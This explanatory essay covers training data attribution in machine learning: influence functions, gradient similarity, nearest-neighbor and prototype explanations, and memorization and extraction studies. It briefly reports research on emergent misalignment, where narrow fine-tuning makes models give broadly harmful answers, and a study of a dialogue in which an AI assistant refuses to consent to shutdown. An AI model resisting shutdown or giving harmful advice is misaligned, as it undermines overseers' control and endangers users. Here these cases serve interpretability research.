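# Do nearest-example explanations hide the diffuse data that shapes model outputs?

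## How an output is traced back to training examples

Training data attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring the examples the model learned from. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form, in which a method takes an output and gives each training example a score for its importance to that output. There can be millions of scores, so in practice people look only at a top-k list of perhaps five or ten of the highest-ranked examples. When the examples are ranked by their resemblance to the case being explained, the list is a nearest-example explanation.

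Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether bleach and vinegar make a good bathroom cleaner. The chatbot says they do and that they clean better when mixed in one bucket, though the mixture gives off chlorine gas. An auditor asks the company where the answer came from, and the company sends back ten training documents with a note calling them "the source". If the auditor has the company retrain the model without those ten, the answer may disappear, or it may come back word for word. The result depends on how the company picked the ten and on how many other documents pushed the model toward the same answer.

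### Weights, loss, gradients and embeddings

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a piece of text into a probability for each possible next word. During training, the model is shown real text and its weights are adjusted so that the words that actually came next become more probable. The loss measures how badly the model did on an example, and it is lower when the model gave the real continuation a higher probability. Developers usually train in stages. Pretraining, a long first run over web pages, books and code, gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning, a shorter run on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as sample conversations, gives it the manner of an assistant.

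A training document affects a model's weights through its gradient. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss on that document would rise if the weight increased slightly. A training step moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction. Each document therefore makes a small change to the weights, and the finished model is the result of an enormous number of these changes added together, with no separate record of each document that someone could look up.

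An embedding is a long list of numbers that describes an input. Each layer of the network produces one for a text, and texts that the network processes similarly tend to have embeddings that are close together. Measuring the distance between two embeddings takes little computation, which is much of the reason nearest-example explanations are popular.

### Similarity, support and influence

The auditor might want to know whether the ten documents look like the answer (similarity), whether they contain what it claims (support), or whether the answer would have been different without them (influence). A list that is enough to answer one of these questions can be useless for the others.

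Large systems often trace outputs to training examples by measuring similarity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a language model with built-in attribution that retrieves the training passages whose representations lie nearest to a given output. The paper states that this does not estimate the effect of removing a passage, which would be intractable to calculate at that scale.

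Whether a source supports an output depends only on the two texts. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source "corroborative" if it states the output word for word, paraphrases it or logically implies it. Their running example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. An astronomy fact sheet with that figure corroborates the answer whether or not the model ever saw the sheet, and it would corroborate the same answer from any other model.

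How closely a training document resembles an output is a poor guide to whether it supports that output. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist, trained nine language models on them, and asked questions whose answers appeared only in those articles. For each article they also made "anti-documents", which keep the topic, the names and much of the wording but drop or alter the fact in question. Averaged over plain and deliberately disguised questions, the best of eleven standard retrieval methods ranked a true source in its top ten only 37 percent of the time.

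Influence depends on how training shaped the model. Worledge and colleagues call a source "contributive" to the extent that the model would have behaved differently had it trained without that source. They add that "differently" must be defined. Removing a document may change the probability of "3,475 kilometers" while the model still gives the same diameter. On a stricter standard, the document counts only if the content of the answer changes, say to "at least 3,000 kilometers". Nearly all existing methods measure the change in probability, so they can score a document as influential even when the model would have given the same answer without it.

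Influential documents need not support the output. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on Wikipedia and looked up which sentences had the highest estimated influence on facts the models had learned, such as Paris being the capital of France. Among the top ten sentences for each fact, only 19 percent mentioned both entities in the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66 percent mentioned just one. This pattern is probably partly real, since single mentions are far more common than joint ones and models do learn from loose association. It also seems to be partly an artifact of the scoring, which inflates the weight of very short sentences.

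### Estimating influence without retraining

Under the simplest definition, called leave-one-out, a document's influence is how much the model's output changes when the model is retrained on everything except that document. Scoring a whole training set this way requires one full retraining per document, which is infeasible for a large model.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut over from robust statistics. Deleting a document from a training set of n documents amounts to lowering its share of the total loss from 1/n to zero. So one can work out how the weights would respond to a tiny change in that share, follow the effect through to the output, and scale the answer up to a full deletion. In the notation of Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the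 influence of a training example z on a measurable quantity f is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

where θ stands for the trained weights and L for the loss. It is easiest to read from right to left.

The example gradient, ∇L(z, θ), describes how training on z changes the weights. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. The gradient is small for a document the model already predicts well, which limits that document's influence, and large for a surprising one.

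The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, corrects for the rest of the training data. The Hessian is a square table that records how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights move in each direction. One document's push moves the weights only slightly in directions where the loss curves steeply, because many other examples hold them in place, and much further where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang call this effect the "resistance" of the other training points.

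The behavior gradient, ∇f(θ), converts the movement of the weights into a change in the output being investigated. For the bleach answer, f could be the log-probability of the exact reply, but it can also measure something broader. To estimate the influence of training examples on harmful behavior in general, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, had a second model grade them, and weighted each answer by how far its grade was from the average for its question. This weighting largely cancels out what good and bad answers have in common, such as being in English.

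Suppose a model has two weights, and the harmful answer becomes more probable at the same rate as either one rises, so the behavior gradient is (1, 1). Document X pushes the weights by (3, 0) and document Y by (0, 1). The training loss has curvature 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The influence of X is 3/10 = 0.3, and that of Y is 1/1 = 1. Y has more influence, although X's push is three times as large, because the loss on the other data rises more steeply when the first weight moves than when the second does.

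For a real model, the middle factor, the inverse Hessian, takes the most computation. A model with seven billion weights has a Hessian with about 49 billion billion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Grosse and colleagues handled models with up to 52 billion weights by treating the layers as independent and factoring each layer's part of the Hessian into much smaller matrices.

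A cheaper option is to leave the Hessian out. The justification comes from looking at one training step. A step on example z with step size η moves the weights by −η∇L(z). A small move changes the loss on some other text q by roughly the gradient on q multiplied, entry by entry, with the move, and summed. The loss on q therefore falls by about

$$\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

If the two gradients point the same way, learning z also helps the model produce q. TracIn, a method introduced by Garima, Liu and colleagues in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), adds up the dot product of the two gradients over several copies of the model saved at different points in training. This score is called gradient similarity. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss per step correlated at 0.978. Many researchers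 divide the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, which leaves only the angle between them. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains that a few outlying examples have huge gradients and would otherwise rank near the top of every list.

This shortcut can change how training examples rank. In the two-weight model, leaving out the Hessian gives X a score of 3 and Y a score of 1, which reverses their order. If the lengths are also divided out, X and Y tie at 0.71.

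Gradient similarity compares how two texts would change the model's weights, so it differs from similarity between the texts or their embeddings. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) ran twelve attribution methods on seven fine-tuned base models and found negligible correlation between gradient and embedding rankings.

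Influence can also be negative. When f is the log-probability of an answer, a positive score means that the document made the answer more likely, and a negative score means that it made the answer less likely. Koh and Liang measure the effect on loss instead, so their signs are reversed. In one of their examples, a classifier distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. One training image, correctly labeled as a 7, made the model less confident that a certain test image was a 7, because the two images looked very different to the model.

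All these scores are estimates. Koh and Liang's formula closely matched the results of actual retraining on a simple digit classifier. But its derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upward in every direction, and large neural networks rarely satisfy that. Grosse and colleagues accept that the formula is a poor match to leave-one-out for such networks. They interpret it instead as estimating how the model would change if it had to fit z a little better while keeping its weights and its other outputs close to where they are. Leave-one-out is itself an unreliable benchmark because, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out, it is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining. It can also miss the influence of duplicates. Garima and colleagues observe that deleting one of several near copies of a document is likely to change nothing, even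 though the copies together matter a great deal.

### Four documents, three rankings

In the auditor's example, here are four invented documents that might be in the chatbot's training data, and where each could plausibly rank under each question.

| Document | Similarity to the answer | Support for the answer | Influence on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safety leaflet: never mix bleach and vinegar when cleaning a bathroom | 1st | None; contradicts it | 4th, negative |
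| B. Forum post, one of forty reposts: the two in one bucket get grout whiter than either alone | 3rd | 1st | 3rd, close to zero |
| C. Fine-tuning dialogue: an assistant cheerfully tells a user to walk out of a job without notice | 4th | None | 1st |
| D. Recipe for a bathroom cleaner made of vinegar and baking soda | 2nd | None | 2nd, small |

A nearest-example explanation ranks the leaflet first because it shares nearly all its nouns with the harmful answer. An auditor who relied on that ranking and removed the leaflet would make the chatbot slightly more likely to give the bad advice. The forum post is the only document that makes the claim, but its leave-one-out score is low because removing it leaves thirty-nine copies. The career dialogue has nothing to do with cleaning, but it could still rank first if it taught the model to approve any risky plan a user proposes.

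Researchers have produced the effect behind Document C many times. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data, such as bad career advice. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned on insecure computer code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model Llama 3.3 on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Paulo and colleagues note that harmless versions of the same datasets do not have a comparable effect, so further training alone is not the cause. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues call the harm "broad (yet uneven)", because some test questions draw far worse answers than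 others.

Real top-k lists can be just as hard to interpret. Grosse and colleagues took a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, and searched part of the pretraining data for the passages that most influenced the reply. For an 810-million-weight model, the top passages included one on Anglican bishops in colonial America and one on Israeli coalition politics. Both happened to share words like "continue" and "existing" with the reply. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage was a scene from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew why they cannot stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

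Researchers disagree about how to interpret a list of the most influential training examples. Some expect influence to be concentrated, so that a few examples account for most of the total and a good method can find them. Others expect it to be diffuse, spread over so many examples that none has a noticeable share and the top ten are only the largest of a vast number of tiny contributions. A third view is that single examples are the wrong unit, and that an auditor should trace outputs to groups of documents, concepts or short stretches of text.

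## The case for explaining by neighbors and prototypes

Supporters of nearest-example explanations argue that they resemble how people justify their own judgments. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of radiologists, who compare a suspected tumor with images of typical tumors. Lawyers similarly argue from precedent. *Wrapper Boxes* (Su, Li and Lease, 2023) says that because people naturally reason by analogy, it makes sense to explain a prediction by pointing to particular training examples.

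Examples are also easy to check. Few people could verify the approximation that produces an influence score, but anyone can read a training sentence and see that it has the wrong label. Developers can use examples to find errors and gaps in their data, and someone harmed by an automated decision can dispute the cases behind it.

A further argument applies only to models built to calculate their output from the neighbors. For these models, the list of neighbors is a record of what the model did. In an ordinary network, the neighbors play no part in the calculation, and someone has to look them up afterward.

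### A five-neighbor vote

Suppose the company with the bleach problem adds a filter that labels each chatbot reply "dangerous" or "safe" before the user sees it. The company fine-tunes a network on replies that people have labeled. It then replaces the network's last layer, which turned the embedding into a label, with a nearest-neighbor vote.

To set up the vote, the company runs every labeled reply through the network once and stores the embeddings. When a new reply comes in, the network computes its embedding. The filter measures the straight-line distance from this embedding to every stored one, picks the five closest, and outputs the label most of them have.

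Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the reply that recommends mixing bleach and vinegar has the embedding (2, 3), and these are the six labeled replies closest to it.

| Labeled reply | Label | Embedding | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach and vinegar whiten grout | Dangerous | (2, 4) | 1.0 |
| Baking soda and vinegar clean a sink | Safe | (3.5, 3) | 1.5 |
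| Ammonia makes bleach stronger | Dangerous | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Wipe tiles with diluted vinegar | Safe | (4, 4.5) | 2.5 |
| Pour drain cleaner in after the bleach | Dangerous | (5, 3) | 3.0 |
| Rinse the tub with hot water | Safe | (2, 6.5) | 3.5 |

Three of the first five are dangerous, so the filter labels the new reply dangerous. Those five texts completely explain the vote, because each counted once and no other text counted. The auditor doesn't need a Hessian to find out what would happen without the grout tip. The hot-water tip would move into fifth place, and the label would change to safe by three votes to two.

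The explanation is complete only if the auditor sees all five neighbors. Su and colleagues give an example from their data, a statement that the government should not provide services to people who cannot help themselves. Human raters had called it harmful, but the neighbors' labels produced a benign vote. The nearest training statement made almost the same point about society and was labeled harmful, so someone who saw only that neighbor would have guessed the wrong output.

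### What the swap costs

Su and colleagues tested how much accuracy a language model loses when a simple classifier, which they call a wrapper box, replaces its last layer. They fine-tuned BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large, averaged the embeddings of the words in each text, and passed the average to one of three classifiers. The first takes an unweighted vote among the five nearest training examples. The second is a decision tree, which sorts examples into groups by a chain of yes-or-no rules and gives each group its majority label. The third, L-means, divides the training set into as many clusters as there are labels and gives a new text the label of the nearest cluster center.

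The experiments used two datasets. ToxiGen has 9,900 machine-written statements that people rated for toxicity. E-SNLI has about 569,000 pairs of sentences, to be classified by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The original models were right 81 to 83 percent of the time on ToxiGen and 90 to 92 percent on e-SNLI. In all six comparisons, the five-neighbor vote's accuracy was within one percentage point of the original model's. The kinds of error shifted somewhat. With DeBERTa on ToxiGen, the share of toxic statements the vote caught was 5.6 percentage points lower, but the vote was right more often when it labeled a statement toxic.

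So using the vote reduces accuracy only slightly, at least for sorting short texts into two or three categories. For each test input, Su and colleagues also deleted the nearest training examples that shared the predicted label, one at a time, until the vote changed. With DeBERTa's embeddings, this took a median of 211 deletions on ToxiGen and 77.5 on e-SNLI.

These numbers are much larger than five because when a neighbor is deleted, the next nearest example takes its place. Many more examples with the same label usually lie just beyond the five nearest, and a two-label vote flips only when three examples with the other label get into the first five. For a typical ToxiGen statement, an auditor could delete all five listed texts without changing the predicted label. The list records the calculation exactly, but the label depended on a larger group of interchangeable examples, about 3 percent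 of the training set, and the list shows only the nearest five.

### Prototypes

A model can also compare each input with a fixed set of prototypes, which saves searching the whole training set. Chen and colleagues built an early and widely used version for photographs, called ProtoPNet, and tested it on 200 species of birds. The network computes an embedding for each patch of a photo, in a seven-by-seven grid, and it stores ten prototypes per species. For each prototype it finds the closest patch and converts the distance d into a similarity score

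$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small positive number, so the score is high when the distance is close to zero. A weighted sum of these scores gives each species its total. In one photo of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head, and the wing scored 4.392 against a prototype wing.

Each ProtoPNet prototype begins as a list of numbers that training adjusts freely. The training procedure then replaces it with the embedding of the nearest real patch from a photo of the same species, so the user has a picture to look at. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the resulting explanation: the bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of a typical clay-colored sparrow. Across six network designs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 points less accurate than the ordinary version, and it was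 more accurate with two of them.

Language is harder, because a language model has to score tens of thousands of possible next words at every step. Guide Labs, the company that built Steerling, has built a prototype-based language model called PRISM. *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025) announced it, and *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. All the results are the company's own, some produced with co-authors at Harvard.

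PRISM leaves most of the language model alone and changes the output layer. Let z be the last embedding before the model chooses a word, and let W be the table of weights that turns an embedding into a score for every possible next word. PRISM compares z with a bank of learned prototypes, 16,384 of them in the largest model, and keeps only the most similar, such as the top 32. Each of these prototypes pᵢ gets a weight aᵢ equal to its similarity to z. The weighted prototypes add up to an approximation of z, and the leftover, r, is whatever they miss. Multiplying everything by W gives

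$$Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,(Wp_i)$$

so the score of each candidate word splits into one contribution per prototype plus a leftover. For the sentence "it can be fixed with a little", for instance, one prototype mostly adds to the score of "bit", and another adds to "love", "care" and "effort".

The equation holds for any prototypes, even random ones, because r is defined as the remainder. It explains something only if the remainder is small and the prototypes correspond to something in the training data. Ley and colleagues checked both conditions on a small model trained on children's stories. Deleting the remainder raised the loss from 1.25 to about 1.89, while deleting the prototypes raised it to about 9.3, so the model depends mostly on the prototypes but also substantially on the remainder.

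Training ties the prototypes to the data by pulling each prototype toward a real word-in-context and each word-in-context toward a prototype. Without this pull, the top prototype behind the word "cake" in one story favored "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With it, the top prototype favored "cake", "pastry" and "batter", and the model's loss barely changed.

At 1.6 billion weights, PRISM matched an ordinary model's average score on seven standard tests when both trained on the same collection of web text (48.95 against 48.89 percent). After training on a second collection, PRISM averaged 47.32 percent against the ordinary model's 49.67, and it caught up only after training on five times as much text.

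PRISM's prototypes are cluster centers, and unlike ProtoPNet's they need not equal any training example. To show a user what a prototype stands for, the system looks up the passages most similar to it. Ley and Adebayo report that the matches stop improving after a scan of roughly 1 percent of the training data. The lookup therefore takes little compute, but this result also suggests that close matches exist throughout the training data. If so, the passages a user sees are better understood as examples of a pattern than as its source. By the company's labels, slightly more than half the prototypes stand for word forms and grammar, for which the idea of a single source makes little sense.

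### What made them neighbors

The main objection to all these systems is that the whole training set shaped the embedding. The five-neighbor vote is exact once the embeddings are in place, but the network learned where to put each text from every example it trained on. Deleting the neighbors from the vote does not remove the effect of those examples on the embeddings.

In the filter example, suppose the company fine-tunes the network again without ten thousand unrelated replies, and this halves the second number of every embedding. The bleach reply is now at (2, 1.5). The grout tip is at distance 0.5, the ammonia tip at 1.0, the baking-soda tip at 1.5, the hot-water tip at 1.75 and the diluted-vinegar tip at about 2.1. The drain-cleaner tip is still at 3.0 but is now sixth, so the vote becomes three to two for safe. All six texts are still in the data with their old labels. The output changed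 because the company removed ten thousand texts that would never have appeared on the list.

This case is invented, and the size of the effect in real systems is an open question. But several signs suggest that the embedding determines much of the prediction. One is how well L-means did in the wrapper-box experiments. On ToxiGen, it reduces the entire training set to two cluster centers, yet it came within a point of the original models' accuracy. With DeBERTa, one cluster held 5,154 benign statements and just 26 toxic ones. Fine-tuning had already separated the two kinds of statement almost completely, so the neighbors had little effect on the prediction.

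The neighbors can look odd until one considers how the network learned to place them. In one e-SNLI test pair, the first sentence describes two women hugging while holding to-go packages, and the second says that two women are holding packages. The nearest training pair is about two boys showing off their blue-stained tongues. The subjects are unrelated, but the logical relation is the same, since the second sentence in each pair restates part of the first. The network presumably learned to group pairs by that relation from hundreds of thousands of labeled examples, and this training pair is no more responsible for it than any other.

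Some of the data that shapes an embedding can never appear in an explanation. Chen and colleagues started ProtoPNet from filters trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. Those photographs helped determine which bird patches count as similar, but only bird photos can become prototypes.

An example's nearest neighbors can also depend on the random seed used in training, not just on the data. *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings* (2026) reports that Hellrich and Hahn trained word embeddings repeatedly, changing only the seed, and found that the nearest neighbors varied substantially. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) measures stability as the overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbors in two training runs. Word embeddings are much simpler than a fine-tuned language model, whose neighbors may be more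 stable.

The direct test would be to delete the listed examples, retrain the whole network, and see whether the output changes. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their deletions affected only the vote, not the embeddings. Ley and colleagues concede that retraining could change the layers beneath PRISM's prototypes, and they call for retraining studies.

### When similar does not look similar

The appeal of "this looks like that" depends on the network's measure of similarity matching the user's. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that the two can differ. In one experiment, they altered part of a bird photo with noise too faint for people to notice. ProtoPNet still predicted the right species, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a high similarity score.

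That took deliberate tampering, but their other experiment tested something that could easily happen by accident if training photos came from two different sources. They picked half of the 200 species at random and saved those species' training photos as heavily compressed JPEGs. After training, they showed the network test photos of those species with and without the compression. The two versions looked nearly the same to a person, but the similarity scores fell sharply without the compression. The network had learned to use traces of compression to identify the species, and the prototype display didn't show this to the user.

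The second result is more worrying for an auditor because the explanation was a picture of a bird's head, while the cause was a property spread across every training photo of a hundred species. Hoffmann and colleagues call their paper a caution and do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They found that training on altered images makes ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) instead adds a separate explanation of the prototypes themselves.

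### The defenders' reply

Defenders can answer that they never claimed to explain the embedding. Su and colleagues state that their explanations are faithful to the wrapper box, not to the neural network underneath. On this view, the list gives an exact account of only the last step, whereas influence functions give an uncertain estimate for the whole of training. Ley and colleagues add that retraining is not the only standard for explaining a model. Someone may reasonably want to know how this particular model arrived at an output, regardless of what a differently trained model would have done.

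An auditor can also change the last step directly. With a five-neighbor vote, Su and colleagues could find a set of deletions that flips a given output, and the search took less than a second and required no retraining. Ley and colleagues picked out 86 of PRISM's 16,384 prototypes, whose favored words matched a list of sexual terms, and reduced those prototypes' contributions while the model wrote. Another language model graded the sexual content from 0 to 2, and the average score across 50,000 pairs of texts fell from 0.668 to 0.154. Writing quality stayed about the same.

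This is good evidence that the last step can serve as a control, but weaker evidence about where the sexual content came from. The researchers subtracted five times each prototype's contribution, when subtracting it once would have canceled it. This made the favored words less likely than if the prototypes had contributed nothing. A subtraction that large could suppress a behavior regardless of which training data produced it.

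This argument works well for the company's filter. If the filter mislabels a reply, the auditor can see which five examples' votes produced the error and correct their labels the same day. The argument works less well if the auditor wants to remove all of a text's influence, because deleting the text from the vote doesn't change the network it helped to train. It also doesn't cover the ten documents that the company sent about the chatbot, if the chatbot has an ordinary output layer. Such a chatbot doesn't choose its answers by a vote among documents, so a list of nearest neighbors identifies a cause only if similarity happens to track influence.

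## Rare cases and memorization, where a few examples decide

A nearest-example list is most likely to identify the real cause of an output when the training set contains almost no examples relevant to the case. If only one training example resembles the case, it will come first on the list, and the model's answer probably had no other source.

### Why lone examples matter

Image and text classifiers usually match the given labels on 95 to 100 percent of their training examples, even when they label only 50 to 80 percent of new cases correctly. They must therefore be fitting many labels that can't be predicted from the rest of the data, including some that are plainly wrong. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that fitting such labels can be the only way to get close to the best possible accuracy. The textbook view is that this is overfitting, which a good training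 procedure should prevent.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of case. Photos of birds differ by species, viewpoint and setting. A few kinds are common and a long tail are rare, so a training set drawn from the mixture will contain many kinds exactly once.

Suppose the company trains its filter on 50,000 labeled replies, and only one of them concerns dry ice. That reply suggests keeping leftover dry ice in a screw-top jar, and a rater labeled it dangerous because the gas can burst the jar. The other replies about storing frozen things are all safe, so a network trained without this reply would classify it as safe. To fit the label, the network has to learn an exception for this one example.

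The value of making the exception depends on how often dry ice will come up later. If it comes up once in 50,000 replies, fitting the label prevents about 20 errors in the next million, provided the network then treats other bad advice about dry ice the same way. If it comes up once in 5 million replies, fitting the label will probably prevent none.

A single example doesn't show whether its topic is common enough to be worth fitting. Suppose 100 rare topics each come up once in 50,000 replies, and another 5,000 each come up once in 5 million. On average, a training set of 50,000 replies will contain exactly one reply on each of about 37 of the more common topics and about 50 of the rarer ones. The network can't tell from the data which 37 are worth fitting and which 50 aren't, so the best policy is to fit them all. These topics come up an average of about 0.43 times per 50,000 replies, so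 each lone label the network fails to fit adds about 0.43 expected errors per 50,000 later replies.

Feldman proved a general version of this. For any training procedure,

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} \;+\; \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of lone examples labeled wrongly}]$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

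where n is the size of the training set and α is the frequency of a kind picked at random. A kind with frequency α turns up exactly once with probability nα(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the kinds that turned up once. For the filter, it is the 0.43 in 50,000.

How much error a procedure adds by not fitting one-of-a-kind examples depends on how much of the data belongs to rare kinds. Feldman's example is a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, about 17 percent of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the lowest possible error rate is about 15 percent, and a procedure that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

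The same reasoning applies when some labels are wrong. As long as a lone example's label is more likely to be right than any other label, fitting it improves accuracy on average, even though the network will also fit some mistakes.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that fitting an example improves predictions on other cases of its kind. This is natural for nearest-neighbor methods, and Feldman thinks it likely for deep networks. The second is that the label can't be predicted from the rest of the data. This is less safe for a language model, because its pretraining data may discuss dry ice in thousands of places even if the fine-tuning data mentions it once. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* describes a later proof, based on information theory, that accurate learning requires memorizing lone examples. According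 to the survey, nobody knows how well such results carry over to typical datasets.

### Measuring it with thousands of networks

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They gave each training example a memorization score and each pair of a training example and a test example an influence score. For training example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, in a training set S, the memorization score is

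$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow S}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow S\setminus i}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first term is the probability that a network h trained on all of S labels the example correctly. The second is the same probability for a network trained without it. Both are probabilities because training involves chance, such as random starting weights. If 95 percent of networks trained with the dry-ice reply call it dangerous, and 5 percent of those trained without it do, its score is 0.90. The influence score measures the same difference for a test example j:

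$$\text{infl}(i,j) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow S}[h(x'_j)=y'_j] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow S\setminus i}[h(x'_j)=y'_j]$$

Memorization is therefore an example's influence on itself.

Calculating these scores by leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70 percent of the data. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. About 1,400 of the ImageNet networks had each photo in their training data, and about 600 did not. The difference in accuracy between the two groups estimates the photo's influence, and the same 2,000 networks can be used for every photo.

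About 32 percent of ImageNet's training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Retraining without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing an equal number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but the memorized group included outliers and mislabeled photos, which one might expect to improve accuracy less than random examples do.

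Feldman and Zhang then looked for single training images with a large effect on a single test image of the same class. They required a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence score of at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Test images with a strongly influential training image | Share of the test set | Of these, test images with only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
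| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

In most of the pairs, the two images look very similar. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same shoot. But more than 80 percent of the pairs were below that level, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated photos. For these test images, a nearest-example explanation could well have found the right training image.

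For CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang also retrained without the influential training images, which made up at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 points, and the 888 images accounted for 2.38 of those. This is strong evidence of concentrated influence, because the removal had a large effect on a few test images and almost none on the rest.

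In another experiment, they trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its embeddings, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Just 38 training examples had a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Nearly all the memorization had taken place in the embeddings. Deleting an example from a nearest-neighbor vote doesn't change the embeddings, so this kind of last-layer explanation can't capture that part of the example's effect.

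For about 97 percent of ImageNet's test images and 91 percent of CIFAR-100's, no single training image met the criteria. The influence threshold of 0.15 was also fairly low. At that score, removing the training image makes a correct answer 15 percentage points less likely, so most networks would still give the same answer without it. Each network also trained on only 70 percent of the data, so when an image was left out, its closest substitutes were sometimes missing too. This may have made the image look more influential than it would be in the full set.

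The networks were also image classifiers of a kind common in 2020, trained on at most about a million photos. Nobody has trained thousands of copies of a large language model to calculate the same scores. For generative models, most of the evidence comes from outputs that copy the training data.

### Verbatim copies

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched the output of image generators for copies of training images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, and produced 500 images from each caption. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they flagged those as likely copies, since a generator normally produces something different each time. Among the 175 million generated images, they found near-copies of 107 training images, most of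 which had at least 100 duplicates in the training data.

The search was limited to duplicated images, so it couldn't show that duplication was necessary. Carlini and colleagues therefore also tried images that had no duplicates and looked unlike the rest of the data. Google's Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images they tried. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. A single copy of an unusual image can be enough for a model to reproduce it, but this was rare and depended on the model.

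Text is harder to judge, because a model can produce a training sentence without having memorized it. Any competent model might complete "the committee will meet again on" with words that appear in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 passages from articles that appeared after its training data ended. The model had to continue each passage word for word.

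When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages. It also matched about 1.84 percent of later passages, which it should not have been able to memorize, so predictability could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent copying. With 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74 percent of the training passages and only one later passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data. Long matches are therefore good evidence of memorization, but they are rare on Wikipedia.

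How much a model memorizes can vary greatly between documents. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on whole books. With 100,000 attempts per passage, someone could almost certainly extract passages covering 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. The model showed almost no sign of having memorized *Killer Instinct*, another novel in its training data.

The model had also memorized much more than anyone could realistically extract. As a baseline, Cooper and colleagues used the highest probability the model gave to any passage original to a newer book by the same author. Passages covering 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* had a higher probability than that. Many of them would almost never appear in an output even though the book had clearly made them more likely, so a search for copied text would miss this kind of influence.

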